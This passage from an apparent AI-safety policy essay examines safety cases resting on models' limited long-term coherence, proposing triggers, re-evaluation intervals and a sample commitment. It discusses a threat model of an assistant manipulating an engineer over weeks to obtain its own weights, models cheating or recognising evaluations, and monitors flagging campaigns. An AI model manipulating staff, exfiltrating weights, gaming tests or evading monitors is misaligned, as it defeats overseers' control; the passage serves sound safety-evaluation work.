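The intervals are long for a claim that depends on time horizons. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a campaign when its developer makes the claim, and the half-life model is right, a model on the trend would have a 2% chance after three months, 11% after six and 50% after a year.

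A new model triggers most of these rules, and one often arrives before the deadline. But the developer decides whether a new model is "significantly" more capable or a change is "material". Each in a series of small improvements could fall below these thresholds, even if together they made the safety claim false.

### METR's review and the weight of inability

Claims about what models cannot do still matter in practice in late 2026. In METR's review of 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its July models was low, and they based this judgment more on the models' limited capabilities than on safeguards or alignment training.

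If the conclusion had rested mainly on strong safeguards, it would have been more likely to hold after the release of a more capable model. In its August report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has harmful goals in every setting and nobody has noticed, but says it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

METR's verdict does not specifically support a safety claim based on limited coherence. A model may be unable to cause a catastrophe for many other reasons, such as poor judgement or a failure to hide its actions, and these weaknesses could remain after it learned to sustain a plan for a month. A model could also become able to manipulate one engineer while the overall risk of catastrophe stayed low.

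The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic could veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

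These doubts are especially serious for an inability argument, which could stop holding without anyone noticing if the capabilities whose limits keep the risk low are growing and the tests might not reveal when they have grown too far. The review came about three months after the date of the models it covered. By then, METR's trend implies that the longest time horizon had nearly doubled, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

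### Thresholds that stay undefined until a model is near them

Regular reports are of limited use if nobody knows which result would change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this criticism of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November report on the model's tests. He calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data, the scores rise a little with each model, and then it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

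Mowshowitz's clearest example is the threshold for helping to create new biological weapons. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. But he asked what higher number would have changed the decision, and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

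People can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when it includes a number, as the threshold for automated research shows. One way for Anthropic to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. Shortly before the card appeared, METR had estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic was close to a doubling. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The number was public, but they could still dispute what it measured and whether the other conditions applied.

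Anthropic had also revised the definition in April and July, as its models approached the threshold. It said in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The changes may have improved the definition, but a threshold that moves as a model approaches it gives outsiders little protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

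Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Its best tests change so often that a list in the policy would soon be out of date. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind similarly says it is leaving its manipulation level open to change because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

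Developers can treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they cannot show that it hasn't. OpenAI says that it has done this with some models, and that it sets performance levels for its tests in advance. When Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out an earlier threshold for automated research, it committed to writing a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which meant that the safety work no longer depended on a close judgement about one number.

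That approach suits a coherence claim because the developer is the one asserting that the model cannot do something. The developer may need freedom to improve its tests, but it can still state beforehand which result would refute the claim. In September, Cotra (2026) observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify or prove false. Cotra also considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, which is about as long as Anthropic and OpenAI allow between regular reviews.

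## Triggers and re-evaluation dates for such a safety case

A developer that relies on a coherence claim can make it checkable by stating in advance which events would end it and the date it expires otherwise. The closest published approach is the dynamic safety case, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes it, developers link each claim to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and a partly automated system helps them revise the case as the measurements change. For a coherence claim, one indicator might be the longest simulated campaign the model can complete.

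Older industries use both fixed dates and events to decide when to re-evaluate a safety case. The operator of a British offshore oil or gas installation has to review its safety case thoroughly at least every five years, and any revision that makes a material change takes effect only after the regulator accepts it. Five years suits a steel platform but is too long for a safety case that depends on AI's limited long-term coherence. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double nearly 17 times in five years and grow about 100,000-fold.

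Google DeepMind chose a much shorter period for a safety case it published in 2025. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, and it limited the argument to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) criticised this limit as informal because it was not tied to anything measurable. The paper recommends that a safety case name the events that force a reassessment, set up ways to collect data from real use, and state the model version, deployment and capability level beyond which it no longer holds. It warns that otherwise even a well-built case "degrades silently".

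They also point out that developers are trying to build many of the abilities that models must lack for such a case to hold. This is especially true of coherence, because customers pay for models that can finish long tasks.

### Five kinds of trigger

Nobody appears to have published a set of triggers for a coherence claim, but the ways its premises can fail suggest five kinds: capability, deployment, training, incident and loss of measurement. The thresholds in the examples below are illustrative.

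A capability trigger fires when a test result reaches the edge of the buffer. The software time horizon can give an early warning, but a test that runs over several sessions is closer to what the safety case claims, and it can measure the buffer directly. In all three curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data, success depends only on the ratio of a task's length to the model's horizon. A model's success rate on one-week campaigns today is therefore the rate to expect on four-week campaigns once the horizon has doubled twice. A developer that wants a buffer of two doublings can test campaigns a quarter as long as the one it is worried about. The trigger fires if the model succeeds at those more often than the developer would tolerate at full length.

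With this method, the developer doesn't have to guess the transfer factor or choose a curve, which are the two weakest parts of the shelf-life formula. The method still assumes that the horizon for manipulation doubles about as fast as the horizon for software.

The safety case needs a deployment trigger for changes around the model, such as switching on persistent memory, allowing longer sessions, letting copies of the model share notes, or connecting the assistant to new people. Barrett and colleagues divide a deployed AI system into 11 components, including its memory, its tools and the staff who review its work. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. A measurable version of this trigger is any change that lets the assistant carry information for longer, or to more people, than it could during the test.

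Giving an assistant access to new people can invalidate a coherence claim as well as prompt a test of it. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues use the case to show that severe harm requires only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls, not top human-level stealth. If an assistant starts talking to someone who can approve a change like that alone, the claim's first premise, that serious harm takes a long campaign, may no longer hold, even if the model is still forgetful.

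A training trigger fires when the developer plans another round of training on long tasks, before the new model is finished. It might apply to any training on tasks more than twice as long as those used before the last test, or to any reward that depends on what a person does after a conversation. The next scheduled test could come too late, because horizons rise in jumps. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated horizon rose from 5.3 hours to 12, so one release would have used up 1.2 doublings of a developer's buffer.

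An incident trigger needs a definition that staff can apply without debate. For example, the trigger could be that the model maintains the same false statement to the same person, or hides the same action from them, on two separate days. An office assistant that did something similar to Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments would count. One confirmed case shows that the model can sustain a deception for at least that long, so the developer should suspend the safety claim the same day and investigate afterwards.

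### Why a broken test should end the claim

Loss of measurement means the test can no longer show whether the claim is true. The model may have reached the top of the test's range, found ways to cheat, or detected that it is being tested.

All three have already happened. From May to November 2026, METR had no reliable way to measure horizons above 16 hours with its public suite. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have doubled 1.8 times in that period, so a developer with a buffer of two doublings would have used up nearly all of it without a usable measurement. By early March, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already extended to 66 hours, two and a half doublings above the central estimate, so the margin of error would have exceeded a two-doubling buffer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating changed the measured horizon by more than four and a half doublings.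 The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes model capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

A developer could declare its measurement unusable if the upper end of the 95% interval passes the level at which the claim fails, or if cheating or recognising the test changes the model's behaviour in more than 5% of runs. A manipulation test with a figure like the 43% from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 would far exceed the 5% limit.

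After any other trigger, the developer can rerun the test and perhaps renew the claim. If the test itself is broken, rerunning it won't help, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the claim lapses or the last good result stands until new evidence arrives. Letting the claim lapse is the better default, because the evidence for an inability claim is that the model fails the test, and a model may fail a broken test even if it has the ability. Tests also tend to break because models have improved. A model needs skill to reach the top of a test's range, find an exploit or recognise an evaluation, so losing the measurement is itself some evidence against the claim.

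Letting the claim lapse when its test stops working also gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test before the old one fails. If the old result stood instead, a company that expected a bad result would gain by not fixing the test.

Some harmless models will lose their claims this way, perhaps because of a simple software fault. That is tolerable because a model can stay in use after its claim lapses, as long as the developer relies on a reason for safety other than limited coherence.

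### The longest safe interval

A fixed re-evaluation date does not depend on somebody noticing a change, as most triggers do. Few companies had committed to one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they test their models. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% because it had specified a test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

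How long a company can safely wait depends on its buffer. The next test has to start early enough for the developer to finish it and, if the model fails, to put other safeguards in place before the buffer runs out. No published policy seems to contain the resulting formula, but it needs only arithmetic:

longest safe interval = (buffer in doublings × doubling time) − testing time − response time

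The interval runs from the start of one test to the start of the next. Suppose testing takes half a month, in line with the one to two weeks or more METR needs for an evaluation, and the developer needs a month to put other safeguards in place. The table gives the interval in months for the central estimate of the current doubling time and both ends of its 95% range.

| Buffer | Doubling time of 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months |
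|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2 doublings | 2.7 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 3 doublings | 4.8 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| 4 doublings | 6.9 | 12.9 | 18.1 |

With a buffer of two doublings, testing every six months is slightly too slow at the central estimate and far too slow in the fastest case, where horizons double every 2.1 months. Even testing every three months would be a little too slow in that case. To keep a six-month schedule at that speed, a developer would need a buffer of 3.6 doublings, meaning the model's horizon would have to be about a twelfth of the dangerous level.

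A developer should plan for the short end of the range, partly because the doubling time may shrink between tests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI may be making research labour at Anthropic about ten times as productive, and thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that the effect will grow as models improve. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, twice as fast as the central estimate, a two-doubling buffer would allow only 2.1 months between tests.

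Errors in the buffer matter as much as errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If a developer bases its buffer on those horizons and an error of that size makes the buffer look too large, a supposed buffer of two doublings is really 0.8. The safe interval then falls to six weeks at the central estimate and to less than a week at the fast end. It is sensible to subtract the likely measurement error from the buffer before applying the formula.

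The doublings may not be equally hard, either. If lengthening a manipulation campaign from one week to four adds little difficulty, as Fithian found over a range of METR's shorter tasks, a model could progress from one-week to four-week campaigns much faster than the formula implies. Testing two-week campaigns as well would help reveal this, because success rates at one and two weeks would then be nearly the same.

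The formula applies to a claim about a product, such as "our office assistant", whose model and software the developer keeps replacing. A claim about one fixed model with fixed tools and a fixed list of users could safely last longer because the model's weights don't improve on their own, although people may still discover better ways to use it.

### A sample commitment for the four-week campaign

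Suppose an AI company wants to make a coherence claim about the assistant in the engineer's office. The four-week campaign takes about 23 hours of work, including preparation, so a one-week version with five conversations takes about six. The company began its last successful test on 1 December 2026. It could publish the following hypothetical commitment.

1. Claim: The assistant cannot carry out a four-week campaign that persuades an engineer to give it its own weights. The claim covers the model, memory system and tools that we tested on 1 December 2026, and the 40 engineers who use the assistant now.
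2. Owner: The head of security owns the claim and can withdraw it without the product team's agreement.
3. Main test: We run 4,603 simulated one-week campaigns with a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Persistent memory is on, and the simulated engineers differ in role, temperament and workload. If a single campaign succeeds, we withdraw the claim.
4. Test of the test: The same model also tries to get a simulated engineer to grant a small, harmless permission in one conversation. If it never succeeds, we treat the main test as broken.
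5. People: Before first making the claim, and once a year after that, we repeat the one-week campaign with 60 paid participants who guard invented secrets. If one of them gives up the secret, we withdraw the claim.
6. Events: We suspend the claim until the assistant passes the main test again if we change the model, its memory, its session length or its list of users; if we train it on longer tasks or on people's reactions; if the best measured software horizon doubles; or if the assistant keeps up a deception with one person on two separate days.
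7. Loss of measurement: The claim lapses if the main test can no longer detect a success, or if cheating or recognition of the test affects more than 5% of runs.
8. Dates: The next main test starts by 19 February 2027 and finishes by 5 March. If the assistant has not passed by then, the claim lapses.
9. Expiry: On the day the claim ends, we switch off the assistant's memory and send every request for access to someone who does not talk to the assistant. If safeguards that do not depend on the claim are not working within a month, we take the assistant away from the engineers.
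10. Record: We publish each result and every change to this commitment, with our reasons.

If all 4,603 simulated campaigns fail, the result meets the standard that Dassanayake and colleagues suggest. If each conversation has ten exchanges of ten seconds each, a one-week campaign takes about eight minutes to simulate, so a company that runs a thousand at once can finish them all in under an hour. The company would need most of the two weeks to prepare scenarios and check transcripts for cheating.

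The dates assume a doubling time of 2.1 months, at which rate the two-doubling buffer would run out on about 8 April 2027. If the February test fails on its last day, the month for putting other safeguards in place ends on 5 April, about three days before the buffer would run out.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguards that could take over when the claim expires. Detection monitors conversations between the model and employees for signs of manipulation. Disruption controls what information passes between them and how it is presented. Fortification strengthens the people and technical systems that the model might exploit. A company that builds these safeguards in advance could cut its response time from a month to a few days. One that starts only after the claim expires may need much longer, and each extra month of response time shortens the safe interval by a month.

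The small test in clause 4 guards against a misleading pass. A model that never gets even a harmless permission may be failing because the simulated engineers refuse everything, or because the testers used it badly. The test also helps to show why the model fails. If the cause is limited coherence, the model should succeed less often as campaigns get longer. If it does just as badly in a single conversation as over a week of them, something else is stopping it, and the company is tracking the wrong weakness.

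Passing would still leave substantial risk. If an assistant tried to manipulate 40 engineers, with an independent 0.1% chance of success on each, it would have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once.

The best models might not pass. Under the half-life model with a transfer factor of 10, an assistant has less than a 0.1% chance of completing a one-week campaign only if its software horizon is below about six hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A reasonable guess for the best models a year later is 40 hours, which would require a transfer factor of about 70, or one in the thousands under the log-logistic curve. The commitment is therefore more realistic for a small or older model than for a new frontier model.

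### Proxies, costs and gaming

The sample commitment uses the software horizon only to bring the next test forward, because it may be a poor measure of a model's ability to manipulate. Naam calculates ratios of 33 and 41 between METR-style horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google, a gap of more than five doublings, which is larger than any buffer in the table. If the software horizon overstates the model's ability to manipulate, the company runs a test sooner than it needed to. A low software horizon never renews the claim, because a model could be better at manipulation than at programming.

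A study with people might take three months, including recruitment, a four-week campaign and analysis. If the company used such a study as its regular test, a two-doubling buffer would leave an interval of 3.2 months at the central estimate and about six days at the fast end. The company would have to start the next study almost as soon as it finished the last.

Testing one-week campaigns on 60 people takes much less participant time, about 50 hours for five ten-minute conversations each. If nobody gives up the secret, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 5%, a bound still far above 0.1%. The study is meant to show whether simulated engineers are harder to fool than real people, which the company needs to know more than it needs a precise percentage. If participants give in and simulated engineers do not, the simulation has been giving false reassurance.

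Outside review is also slow relative to how long the claim can hold. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case, and Barrett and colleagues completed only one round of comments. Horizons would grow about 1.8-fold in that time. An outside team could review the whole argument once, before the company first relies on it, and then examine only new results and anything that has changed.

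Fixed thresholds also give companies a reason to game the test. To pass, a company needs its model to score low, whereas on most benchmarks it wants a high score and may train the model on similar tasks. It can get a low score with little effort by using a clumsy prompt, a poor memory system or a version of the model that still refuses to manipulate. Stelling and colleagues found that five of the 12 companies' frameworks gave no indication that the company would try to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. None of the 12 frameworks committed the company not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

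The company could hire an outside team to write secret scenarios and pay the team a bonus for every campaign that succeeds, which would give it a reason to want the model to do well. The company could also compare each new model with the last one that went through the full test, rather than with the previous release. Otherwise, four upgrades that each raise the horizon by 40% could add up to nearly two doublings even though each looks minor. The public record of changes matters because, as Stelling and colleagues argue, outsiders cannot otherwise tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

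A determined company could still get around these measures. It would still choose how gullible the simulated engineers are, and it could word a deployment change so that it seemed to fall outside the list. The owner's independence offers some protection, but few companies have a suitable person. Across the 12 frameworks, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

### Using the claim only as support

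Even someone who accepts all these answers could doubt that the claim is worth making, because it needs a new test every 11 or 12 weeks, a product team can void it in an afternoon by changing the memory settings, and a pass does not prove much. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy on the tasks it was given, but only weak support to the conclusion that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. Coherence tests have the same limitation, because a model that fails in a simulation might still succeed in a real office.

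For frontier models, this objection is mostly right. A company that lets such a model talk to people with access to its weights shouldn't depend on the model losing track of its plan. The claim may still help support other arguments, as long as the company doesn't count it twice.

Suppose that limited coherence keeps the chance of a successful campaign to 5%, and that monitoring misses 10% of campaigns. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% chance of an undetected success, but only if successful campaigns are no harder to detect than the rest. A model that can stay consistent for a month is probably also better at avoiding suspicion, so the campaigns most likely to succeed may be the ones that monitors miss. Without evidence about that connection, the company can rely only on the smaller of its two figures, 5%, which rises to 10% when the coherence claim lapses.

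Long manipulation campaigns can be easier to catch even after models become coherent, because every extra conversation gives monitors another chance to flag the assistant. If monitors have a 10% chance of flagging each conversation, independently of the others, they will catch a campaign of twenty conversations 88% of the time, but a campaign of two only 19% of the time. A company could therefore measure the shortest campaign that succeeds in its simulations and use that figure in a control argument. The argument can work even if the model forgets nothing, as long as serious harm takes many conversations. The company should repeat the measurement with each new model, since a more persuasive one may need fewer conversations.

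Mixing inability and control arguments can hide how much a safety case depends on each. Google DeepMind presented its safety case as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues noticed that it also relied on human oversight, which belongs in a control argument. A company can test whether limited coherence is only a supporting argument by removing it from the safety case. If the remaining arguments are not enough to establish that the risk is below the company's threshold, the case still depends on limited coherence and needs the full set of triggers and dates.
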